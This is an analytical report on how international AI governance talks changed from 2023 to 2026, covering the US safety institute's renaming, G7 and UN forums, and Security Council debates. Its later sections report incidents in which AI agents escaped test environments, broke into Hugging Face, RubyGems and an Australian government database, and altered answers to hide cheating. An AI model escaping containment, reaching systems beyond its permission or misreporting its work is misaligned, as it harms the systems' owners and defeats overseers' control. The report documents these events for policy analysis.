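The American change was more political. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The center would still test models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, but his examples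 did not include loss of control. CAISI would also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, search them for backdoors, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published a statement welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission. Both were partly right. The agency continued testing, but it now also had the job of opposing regulations made by other governments, which had regarded it as a scientific partner.

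The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco, aiming to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain coordinates, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

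The new name omits the word "safety", but no member has left. The members are the EU and nine countries, including the United States. They met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this guidance, which covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable. The new name may have helped to keep the American government involved, although the members have not said so.

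### The G7 from Hiroshima to Évian

The G7 is a useful test because China does not belong to it. Its members cannot have dropped safety for fear that Chinese delegates would block a text or learn something from the discussion, though they may still have worried about Chinese competition.

During Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process, talks on the opportunities and risks of AI systems that generate text and images. The members agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers, under which companies would invest in cybersecurity and test their models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves. Ben Buchanan, a former adviser in the Biden White House, said the drafters had relied heavily on promises that American companies had already made to that administration. Risk was still prominent in 2024, when Pope Francis addressed the leaders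 in Apulia and called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

In June 2025, G7 leaders meeting in Kananaskis, Canada, issued a statement on AI for prosperity. Kraus found that it never used the word "safety". The leaders' main concerns were the strain on power grids and the danger of missing out on the technology. The G7 was still interested in digital technology. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) calculates that 47 per cent of the leaders' commitments that year concerned digital matters, a share that had grown for years.

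Risk returned to the agenda a year later in Évian, France, in a different form. The US government had just suspended foreign access to Anthropic's most capable models. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with executives from every other G7 country and India, joined the leaders for a working session on 17 June 2026. In the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable and resilient growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and "potential risks" of AI, and asked their cybersecurity experts to share more information.

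They also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. This would help the partners defend themselves against rivals like China, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Unnamed sources in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) said more bluntly that anyone who did not want China to catch up should set up trusted partners to exchange innovations.

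But the suspension had also reminded the other members how much they depended on the United States. Bitter thinks none of them wanted to remain so dependent, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying on a small number of suppliers. The allies were therefore negotiating over competition with both China and American companies.

### Which causes does the evidence support?

Domestic politics explains much of the American change, independently of rivalry with China. Kraus writes that some Republicans believe "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, accused a policy group of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". The suspicion has some basis. Officials have used the term to cover misinformation, diversity and climate change, all of which appear in the G7's code of conduct. The administration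 also resents European fines on American technology companies, which Trump has called a form of taxation.

Company pressure is easiest to see in France. French officials proposed bringing general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, but 18 months later, in late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and asking for voluntary self-regulation. In the meantime, ChatGPT had appeared and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister and founding member of Macron's party, warned that heavy compliance costs "could kill Mistral".

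Kraus infers that lobbying probably influenced the government, which is plausible but not proven. Macron had supported start-ups since 2017 and may have needed little persuading. France was resisting binding rules at home at about the time it signed the Bletchley Declaration, so Trump's later return to office cannot have been the cause. Company pressure continued after Paris. Fuelle and Lang report that 44 European chief executives asked in 2025 for a delay to the AI Act.

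Competition with China is an openly stated reason for other steps, including CAISI's instructions to study adversaries' systems and the trusted-partners scheme. At an event called "Winning the AI Race" in July 2025, Trump signed an order speeding up permits for data centres and compared American electricity plans with China's. That year NATO summarised a plan to bring new technologies into use within 24 months, and accepted some extra risk to "win the technology adoption race".

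For European governments, however, the stronger competitor in the AI race was the United States, not China. When France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation, they wanted European companies to have a voice in the "global race of AI". Kraus cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 and China 15 per cent.

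The domestic explanation fits France well and Britain reasonably well. British ministers were looking for growth and left the institute's work on severe risks largely intact. The explanation is harder to test for the United States, where the same officials wanted lighter regulation both for its own sake and to beat China. They might well have opposed the Paris statement even without the rivalry with China, but there is no similar American administration without that rivalry to compare them with.

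"Retreat" is also too strong a word to cover everything on Kraus's list. He acknowledges several exceptions, including new state laws in America, continued joint testing by the institutes, and the first dialogue on AI between Britain and China. Some of his other evidence concerns domestic legislation, such as the European Commission's withdrawal of a directive on AI liability, which affects companies more directly than diplomacy.

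### The case for putting growth and security first

American officials defend their position by arguing that regulation would deny people the benefits of AI to prevent harms that may never happen. Vance said in Paris that restricting development would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The White House's action plan of July 2025 called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Lutnick's preference for demonstrable risks follows the same reasoning, since officials can more easily test whether a model helps someone attack a computer network than whether people might one day lose control of it.

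Kraus accepts part of this. AI could improve medicine, transport and scientific research, and rules written too early may fit badly later. For example, a government might require developers to test every model above a certain size once, before release. That rule assumes training ends before release, and would work poorly if models kept improving while people used them.

He replies that delay has its own risks. Countries with different interests can take years to reach agreements, AI has no established international institution comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments still lack reliable ways to check whether others are complying. If a serious threat appeared, they would have to create all of these in a hurry. An early disaster could also damage public trust and slow adoption, which the advocates of growth want to avoid.

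The British defence is more moderate. Kyle presented security as a condition of growth, arguing that the country could not seize the opportunities of AI unless it reduced the risks. Fuelle and Lang similarly defend testing on the grounds that businesses want certainty and will adopt systems they trust. This position is reasonable, but it leaves out people who are harmed by biased decisions and are neither investors nor a security problem.

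Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was dismayed by the Paris summit, advised against trying to return the Indian summit to Bletchley's aims. He thought combining extreme risks with growth, diversity and social harms would produce confusion and weak texts. He preferred separate talks on the most advanced models, partly because the United States might accept them more readily than broad regulation.

By June 2026 Macron had changed his emphasis. Sixteen months after calling for acceleration in Paris, he told the Évian summit that "the possibility and the necessity of regulation have now become imperative", according to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine". In their economic statement the same day, the leaders asked their officials for more discussion and set no new rules for the companies.

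## Two opposed views of the United Nations' role

Less than three weeks after the Évian summit, the United Nations opened its own meeting on AI in Geneva, which every country could attend. The Trump administration had opposed the new forum since the previous autumn, while many developing countries wanted it and China supported them. Both camps believed that the Bletchley Park safety agenda had never been neutral. American officials suspected it was an excuse to regulate American companies, and many developing countries saw it as a list of priorities that a few rich states had drawn up without them.

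### How the UN came to have a forum on AI

The General Assembly passed its first resolutions devoted to AI in 2024. In March it adopted an American text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July a Chinese one on capacity-building. Both passed without a vote, and each country supported the other's resolution. The texts were similar, since both endorsed safe AI and called for help for developing countries. The Chinese text also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, probably as a polite objection to export controls. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI.

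That September an advisory body set up by the secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended creating a scientific panel, modelled on those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. The advisers wanted the dialogue to work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington foreign-policy institute. Member states committed themselves to both institutions the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology.

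Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly established both bodies by consensus in resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Any member could have asked for a vote. The United States did not, but a month later it denounced global governance of AI.

Members agreed more easily because the text was modest. It excluded military uses and gave the Dialogue no power to make rules. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the Dialogue's task is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", with the aim of supporting sustainable development and closing digital divides. CSIS calls the result a "minimum common denominator".

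The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the scientific panel's 40 members in a recorded vote. The 117 states in favour included China, Russia and America's European allies, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

### The American case against global governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the American position to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's formal launch. He rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called existential risk an "ideological fixation". CSIS points out that American officials had not taken so strong a position when they refused to sign the Paris statement that February.

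Kratsios repeated the message at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, saying that AI could not bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. The US government still endorsed the summit's voluntary declaration, so it evidently does not object to every joint text.

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he now wanted everyone to call "super intelligence". He likened people who warn that AI will kill everyone to those who warned about global warming, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. But he promised that his government would watch AI closely through the Justice Department, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation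 on AI* (2026).

The next day Kratsios gave the Security Council a more careful version. He listed what the government had done at home, including testing new models with the leading companies and setting up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. So the administration accepts that there are risks to manage but denies that an international body should manage them.

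A good argument for this view is that a regulator able to stop the training of a model anywhere would be among the most powerful institutions ever created, and governments that censor their own citizens would help run it. In its 2025 action plan, the White House complained that the Chinese Communist Party was gaining influence over international efforts of this kind. If a global regulator made a serious mistake, no country would be free to try something else. Under national rules, a country that regulates badly can copy its neighbour, and its voters can remove the people responsible. Kratsios relied on this last point when he told the Council that America's elected representatives would legislate for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people.

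He also argued that it was too early. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. If a treaty defined dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, for example, it would not cover a small model distilled from a dangerous one, and nearly two hundred governments might have to agree before anyone could correct the definition.

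Kratsios recommends that states share good practice and build expertise at home instead of adopting global rules. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told governments that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best available technology while their own companies developed. He said complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country. Along with this advice, the United States offered partnership on the American "stack", the chips, software and models that make up an AI system, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The advice is sensible for a small country and also greatly benefits American exporters. CSIS describes the executive order behind the export programme as an effort to maintain American technological dominance by spreading the country's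 standards along with its products. Governments that accept the offer will also remember that Washington abruptly suspended access to Fable 5.

Parts of the administration's argument undercut its own position. If governments do not yet understand AI, a scientific panel to explain it to them seems a reasonable first step, but the United States voted against appointing one. Kratsios also recommends that the UN share best practices, which is the Dialogue's official task. His real worry is where the talks might lead. He told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. The worry has some basis. In 2025 Guterres called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", and a year later France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN.

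Kratsios has argued differently about regulation inside the United States. According to Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, he defended an order by Trump that sought to block state AI laws, telling Congress that a patchwork of rules favoured the largest technology companies because they could best afford to comply. Country-by-country regulation would create a much larger patchwork. Kratsios could reply that Congress can replace state rules with a single law and that the world has no similar legislature, but a small company that sells in forty countries would still bear the cost he described.

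Power could also become concentrated without a world regulator. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Council in 2025 that very capable models could concentrate economic, political or military power in a few companies or countries, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Leaving AI to national governments would limit a world regulator's power, but most governments have no authority over the companies that build the strongest models.

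### The developing countries' case for access

Developing countries' first concern is unequal access to AI. At the Dialogue's launch, Iraq spoke for China and the G77, the UN's main coalition of developing countries, and asked for meaningful steps to reduce disparities in infrastructure and technical skills. Guterres made the same request to the Security Council and said he had proposed voluntary ways to fund this work.

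The inequality affects how well the technology works as well as who profits from it. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told the Council that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models. She said these models perform worse in many languages other than English and reflect narrow cultural assumptions. For a health ministry in a poor country, the most immediate danger may be a diagnostic system that works poorly for its patients, or having no such system while richer neighbours use one. The ministry can do very little about a laboratory in California losing control of a model, so it has little part in the discussion when diplomats talk mostly about that danger.

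Another argument, based on consent, is that people in Kenya or Peru have as strong a claim as people in Britain to a say in preventing an AI disaster that could harm everyone. A meeting cannot satisfy this claim if its host chooses whom to invite, however good the host's intentions. The UN promotes the Dialogue on these grounds, as the first forum where every country has "a seat at the table of AI".

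Some campaigners want more than a place in the talks. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN consultation, asked states to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities". This principle from climate diplomacy means that all countries share a duty but richer ones bear more of it. The forum argued for it because it believes the digital economy has done long-term damage to the South by extracting its resources.

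However, a forum can give governments an equal voice without giving one to their people, and it may offer dissidents or language minorities no protection from a government that misuses AI. CSIS notes that many developing countries insisted on their sovereignty and the right of states to shape the scientific panel, while many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit. It also asks how undemocratic states might use their influence.

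### China's reasons are different

China supports the developing countries' case and presents itself as one of them. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, warned in 2025 against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations". A year later, its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, used almost the same metaphor and accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony".

But China itself has frontier developers, large data centres and many skilled engineers, and its main grievance is American export controls. Ma condemned "high fences around a small yard", a phrase for the American policy of strictly guarding a narrow set of technologies. A country with few engineers and unreliable electricity has more urgent problems than this policy. China also gains from holding the talks at the UN. CSIS argues that standards made by international consensus would dilute American influence,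 and that Beijing sees the UN as a chance to win goodwill while Washington withdraws.

China's support can still help other countries, whatever Beijing's motives. A university in Ghana, for example, can benefit from cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. But China's interests and those of developing countries may diverge if developing countries start asking who should pay. Differentiated responsibilities would raise the awkward question of whether China, which has long claimed developing-country status in climate talks, should give help or receive it.

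Russia does not fully share either view. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, its deputy ambassador told the Security Council in 2026 that human control over AI came first, but that each state should decide on controls for itself and that talks should be inclusive, consensual and between governments. The position on national controls is close to what Kratsios said, as Russia and the United States both want to keep regulation national. But Russia is willing to discuss regulation in a universal forum, and it distrusts forums where companies and campaigners have much say.

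### The first Global Dialogue

The organisers began consulting in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 submissions, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing*. Governments alone ranked capacity-building first. Developing countries form a large majority of the UN's members, so any ranking that counts governments equally will mostly reflect their priorities. The result therefore does not show that rich and poor governments agreed.

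It also does not show that people in developing countries care little about safety. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil-society groups, asked in its submission *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) for agreed "red lines" against uses of AI that threaten human rights, democracy or social well-being. CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and an international human-rights initiative, wanted both dedicated money for capacity-building and commitments that states and companies would be accountable for. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, instead asked that businesses take part "on equal footing with governments" and that the Dialogue complement existing work.

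The contrast between capacity and safety is partly artificial. A government needs skilled staff to test a model before a hospital buys it, or to notice that an intruder in its network is an AI agent. Access to good models can also help with defence. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, told the Security Council that his company used a Chinese model when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Comparable American tools had more restrictions. Attackers would also value having fewer restrictions, so wider access can make both defence and attack easier.

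Still, governments have limited money and attention, and some kinds of capacity-building do nothing to reduce extreme risks. For example, a data centre in Nairobi may help Kenyan companies a great deal, but it will not make a model trained in San Francisco easier to control.

The meeting took place on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. IT-Online reported that Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference at which governments founded the United Nations.

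The result was much smaller, an 18-page summary that Tammsaar and his colleague Egriselda López of El Salvador published on 8 September. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can benefit, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
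- Developers and governments must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and protect children in particular.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Harm to children is the only specific danger in these areas of agreement. They do not include loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons or any limit on what developers may build. The omission is striking because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of the meeting, and the co-chairs published two months later. But the co-chairs were reporting agreement they had heard in early July, before the attack. The scientific panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva, so risk was part of the programme, though delegates agreed on little about it.

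### Does wider participation dilute the discussion of risk?

The Geneva outcome fits the usual trade-off between wide membership and deep cooperation. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the same trade-off in the Dialogue.

But smaller meetings have often had similar results. The G7's 2025 statement on AI avoided the word "safety", even though only seven countries took part. In the summer of 2026 the G7, like the UN, found it easiest to agree about children. Tanner and colleagues list G7 commitments to design systems suited to a child's age and to act together against AI-generated images of sexual abuse. Since rich democracies meeting by themselves settled on the same topic, the number of participants cannot be the whole reason for that choice.

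The Dialogue's mandate may also explain why the summary focused on capacity. Member states had tied the mandate to development and digital divides before the Geneva meeting, so that focus was always likely. Wide participation may still be partly responsible, since the same broad membership wrote the mandate.

Wider participation in talks on AI seems to weaken joint conclusions more than it discourages countries from raising concerns. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), UN officials noted how often speakers worried about control and accountability as well as fair access. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, called in his speech for regulation of AI and large technology companies. The firmest appeal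 came just before the session, when leaders of more than 20 countries asked for binding safety measures on advanced AI. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, did not sign it.

### Does refusing a global body leave cross-border risks unmanaged?

Besides the attack on Hugging Face, a second incident in the summer of 2026 bears on the American position. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and reached files that were not public. Australian legislators can make such intrusions a crime, but they cannot decide how a company in California trains or contains its agents. Kratsios's advice that each country should legislate for its own people suits products sold within its borders but is little help against a system tested abroad.

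A global forum like the Dialogue would not have prevented either incident, because it meets for only two days a year and has no inspectors or power to act in an emergency. The United States did not remove any existing protection when it refused global governance.

Despite its refusal, the United States still tests models at home and works with the other members of the measurement network, formerly a network of safety institutes. In September 2026 it also agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. These arrangements cover only the countries that take part in them. A West African government outside them would have to rely on goodwill or news reports to learn of an escaped AI agent.

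Guterres told the General Assembly that the countries leading in AI must share information about emerging safety risks, a more limited request than one for a world regulator. There is a precedent in the convention that governments agreed on after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. It obliges a state to notify others of a nuclear accident whose fallout might reach them, but gives no outsider control over its reactors. A similar duty for AI would meet most of Kratsios's objections, since it would neither slow research nor require governments to agree on how the technology should develop. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident, and companies would probably resist reporting failures that embarrassed them.

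The United States might refuse even a binding duty to report, because that is still a global rule. The next opportunity to propose one is the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. The Center on International Cooperation expects its co-chairs to seek common understandings on priority areas, which the first co-chairs did not have to do.

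## Have the talks become more cautious?

There is a good case that governments have not become more reluctant to discuss the dangers of AI. The most obvious evidence is that the number of General Assembly speeches mentioning AI rose from five in 2022 to 128 of 194 in 2026. When the debate closed on 28 September, the Assembly's president gave a count in which AI had also come up more often than climate change or human rights, according to *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕* (尚, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

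The claim about climate is doubtful. According to Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026), the president's spokesperson said the next day that nearly three-quarters of participants had raised climate change, which would be about 145 speeches. Her preliminary figure for AI, more than 60 per cent, matches his.

The rise from five to 128 is far too large to be a counting error, but much of it probably has little to do with diplomacy. The lower figure comes from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliaments, newspapers and company boards also talked far more about AI after the release. Without comparable figures for the years in between, nobody can tell from this count how much of the rise followed ChatGPT and how much followed later events.

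The count also gives equal weight to speakers who mentioned AI but wanted opposite things, so it doesn't show how many were candid about its risks or thought it had any. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Macron acknowledged a global race to build frontier models and said France intended to take part, though he also wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, worried that AI would deepen inequality. Trump promised to encourage AI and "not rein it in".

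### The Security Council's four meetings

The Security Council is a better place to look for change because its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) have attended all four of its formal meetings on AI, so their positions can be compared over time. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and the president usually picks a subject for a special meeting. The subject therefore reflects that country's interests as well as the concerns of the Council as a whole.

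Britain called the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI risks in July 2023. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported that James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, warned about disinformation and about AI helping states and armed groups obtain weapons. The American deputy ambassador objected to governments using AI to censor and repress people. China's ambassador wanted to keep AI from becoming a "runaway horse" and supported a central role for the UN in setting principles. Russia's deputy ambassador doubted that the Council should be discussing AI, and said specialists might need several years to discuss it elsewhere. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher invited to speak, went much further than the diplomats and told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

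The United States called the second meeting in December 2024, and Antony Blinken chaired it. He spoke mainly about misuse, including cyberattacks, disinformation and the surveillance of dissidents.

South Korea called the third debate in September 2025. In its concept note, the paper that a host circulates beforehand, it asked about the most immediate risks from the misuse of AI, compliance with international law, and how AI could help peacekeepers, according to *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. None of these questions concerned loss of control. The discussion ranged widely, with Pakistan's defence minister arguing that AI makes it easier to use force and leaves less time for diplomacy, and Somalia's president fearing "digital colonialism", according to the United Nations'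 *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. *AI on the Agenda*, a comment from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, concluded that the Council would need a narrower focus to do more.

Yoshua Bengio did raise loss of control that day. According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he said AI might come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and asked governments to plan for this even if the probability was small. Kratsios dismissed existential risk at the same meeting.

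On 23 September 2026, France devoted a whole Council meeting to Bengio's subject. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Bengio returned, now as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the members, "We could lose control of the future to AI," according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if people managed it poorly, according to Arab News.

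As in 2023, the guests gave the starkest warnings, but this time some governments endorsed them. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. Ed Miliband, his British counterpart, said that governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right". He proposed rigorous testing of frontier models, government access to information about what the companies are doing, and stronger defences for the incidents that testing fails to prevent (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

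The Security Council's permanent members have not all moved in the same direction. Britain went from warning about disinformation and weapons to warning about a disaster that companies could not prevent by themselves. China's language became more practical, with its ambassador asking for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The American delegation spoke in 2023 of working with other countries on the risks of AI to human rights, but by 2025 it was attacking global governance. Russia objected in 2023 to the Council taking up the subject, but by 2026 it was arguing there for national controls.

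Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists only one agreed text among the Council's documents on AI, a presidential statement that Switzerland drafted in October 2024. All fifteen members must consent to such a statement. This one concerned science and technology in general, and in it the members said they would consider scientific advances more systematically.

At the end of 2025, shortly before leaving the Council, Slovenia sought support for a statement on AI itself. Only France, Denmark and Greece joined, so fewer than a third of the members backed it, even though it committed them to little. According to the Stimson Center, the four promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI", which is diplomatic language for keeping a subject under review, and avoided taking a position on how the world should govern AI.

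News reports of the September 2026 meeting mention no resolution or statement. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that members had been due to adopt a statement on terrorism twelve days earlier, after reportedly tense talks, partly over its wording on new technology. Ministers can speak frankly without other countries' approval because a speech commits only their own country, but any permanent member can veto a written Council text.

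The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* similarly concludes that a new Security Council body on AI would need more agreement among the permanent members than exists, and that members developing military AI would resist regulating it. It suggests that the Council could more easily start by using AI in its own work on preventing conflict. Members discussed this use informally on 2 September 2026.

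The same paper is more hopeful about the speeches, arguing that states help to form customary international law if enough of them keep repeating an idea such as "meaningful human control". Customary law is the set of unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Speeches could contribute to such a rule in principle, but states also have to behave as if the rule bound them, and the United States has repeatedly told the Council that it wants no global rules on AI. The speeches are therefore limited evidence that governments have accepted any duty.

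### What the incidents of 2026 changed

By September 2026, loss of control had already occurred in several incidents, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, and Hugging Face's forensic timeline records about 17,600 actions over five days. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' systems during similar tests. The UN's scientific panel published its own account of the Hugging Face attack just as the General Assembly opened. The Australian intrusion reached a government database of health statistics and became public on the day the Security Council met.

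These events gave the Council a clearer reason to take an interest. Its job is to maintain international peace and security, and members had disagreed for years about whether AI was a matter for the Council or for the General Assembly and specialist forums. An AI system that breaks into another country's government computers is much closer to the Council's usual business than a biased hiring program. A European diplomat told Reuters that the risks fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" and asked whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. France also had an argument that didn't depend on the incidents, which was that AI puts expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons within reach of more people.

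The incidents also strengthened the evidence. In 2025 Bengio asked the Council to prepare for something that might happen. A year later he could describe agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide that they had cheated. He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. Their confirmation answers the charge that the companies invented the incidents, but it does not establish how likely a much worse one is, since breaking into a company's servers is far less than permanently escaping human control.

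The guests' proposals changed as well. In 2025 Bengio asked for more research on trustworthy AI, better technology for verifying agreements, and international "red lines". In 2026 he and the three company heads all asked for better incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Bengio wanted a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, Altman wanted fast and accurate classification, and Amodei wanted countries to notify one another of incidents that matter for global security. Clément Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted developers to release the full record of what their agents had done. He also warned against fear-based stories about AI and said science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions.

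Guterres changed his emphasis too. In 2025, his four priorities before the Council were human control over the use of force, regulation, reliable information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI capacity. Days before the Assembly opened in 2026, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. In his speech he called for "the responsible pacing of AI" and for a framework to manage AI's risks under independent oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026).

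France might well have used its presidency to hold a meeting on AI even without the incidents, since it had helped to organise an informal Council meeting on AI in April 2025 and had joined Slovenia's statement that December. The incidents more likely determined which part of the subject it chose. They did not persuade the White House. Kratsios told the Council that concerns about AI were "not a reason to pause its further development".

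Another reason not to make too much of the new frankness is that the companies and the victims had already published the details of the attacks, so discussing them carried little risk of showing a rival what a country's own models could do. A minister who mentioned Hugging Face was repeating what the news had already reported. Diplomats may have spoken more freely about loss of control in 2026 for this reason, while remaining just as guarded about incidents that nobody has made public.

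### What governments agreed to write down

Joint texts are a stricter test than speeches because several governments have to accept the same wording. The table compares five declarations or recommendations and the summary of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva.

| Text | Gravest risk named | Wording of the commitment | Deadline or check | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | Machines making irreversible or life-and-death decisions | States "should" act, voluntarily | Regular reports to UNESCO | China adopted it; the United States was not a member |
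| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Signatories "resolve" to cooperate | Another summit in 2024; no check | Both signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | "Severe risks", including models that evade human oversight | A promise to work out shared risk thresholds | Proposals before the Paris summit | The United States signed; China did not |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Harm to "information integrity" | Signatories "note" earlier safety pledges | Later meetings named; no check | China signed; the United States refused |
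| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Security risks, in general terms | Support for voluntary initiatives | None | Both endorsed it |
| Geneva summary, 2026 | Harm to children | Co-chairs report areas of emerging agreement | Another Dialogue in 2027; no check | No state signed it |

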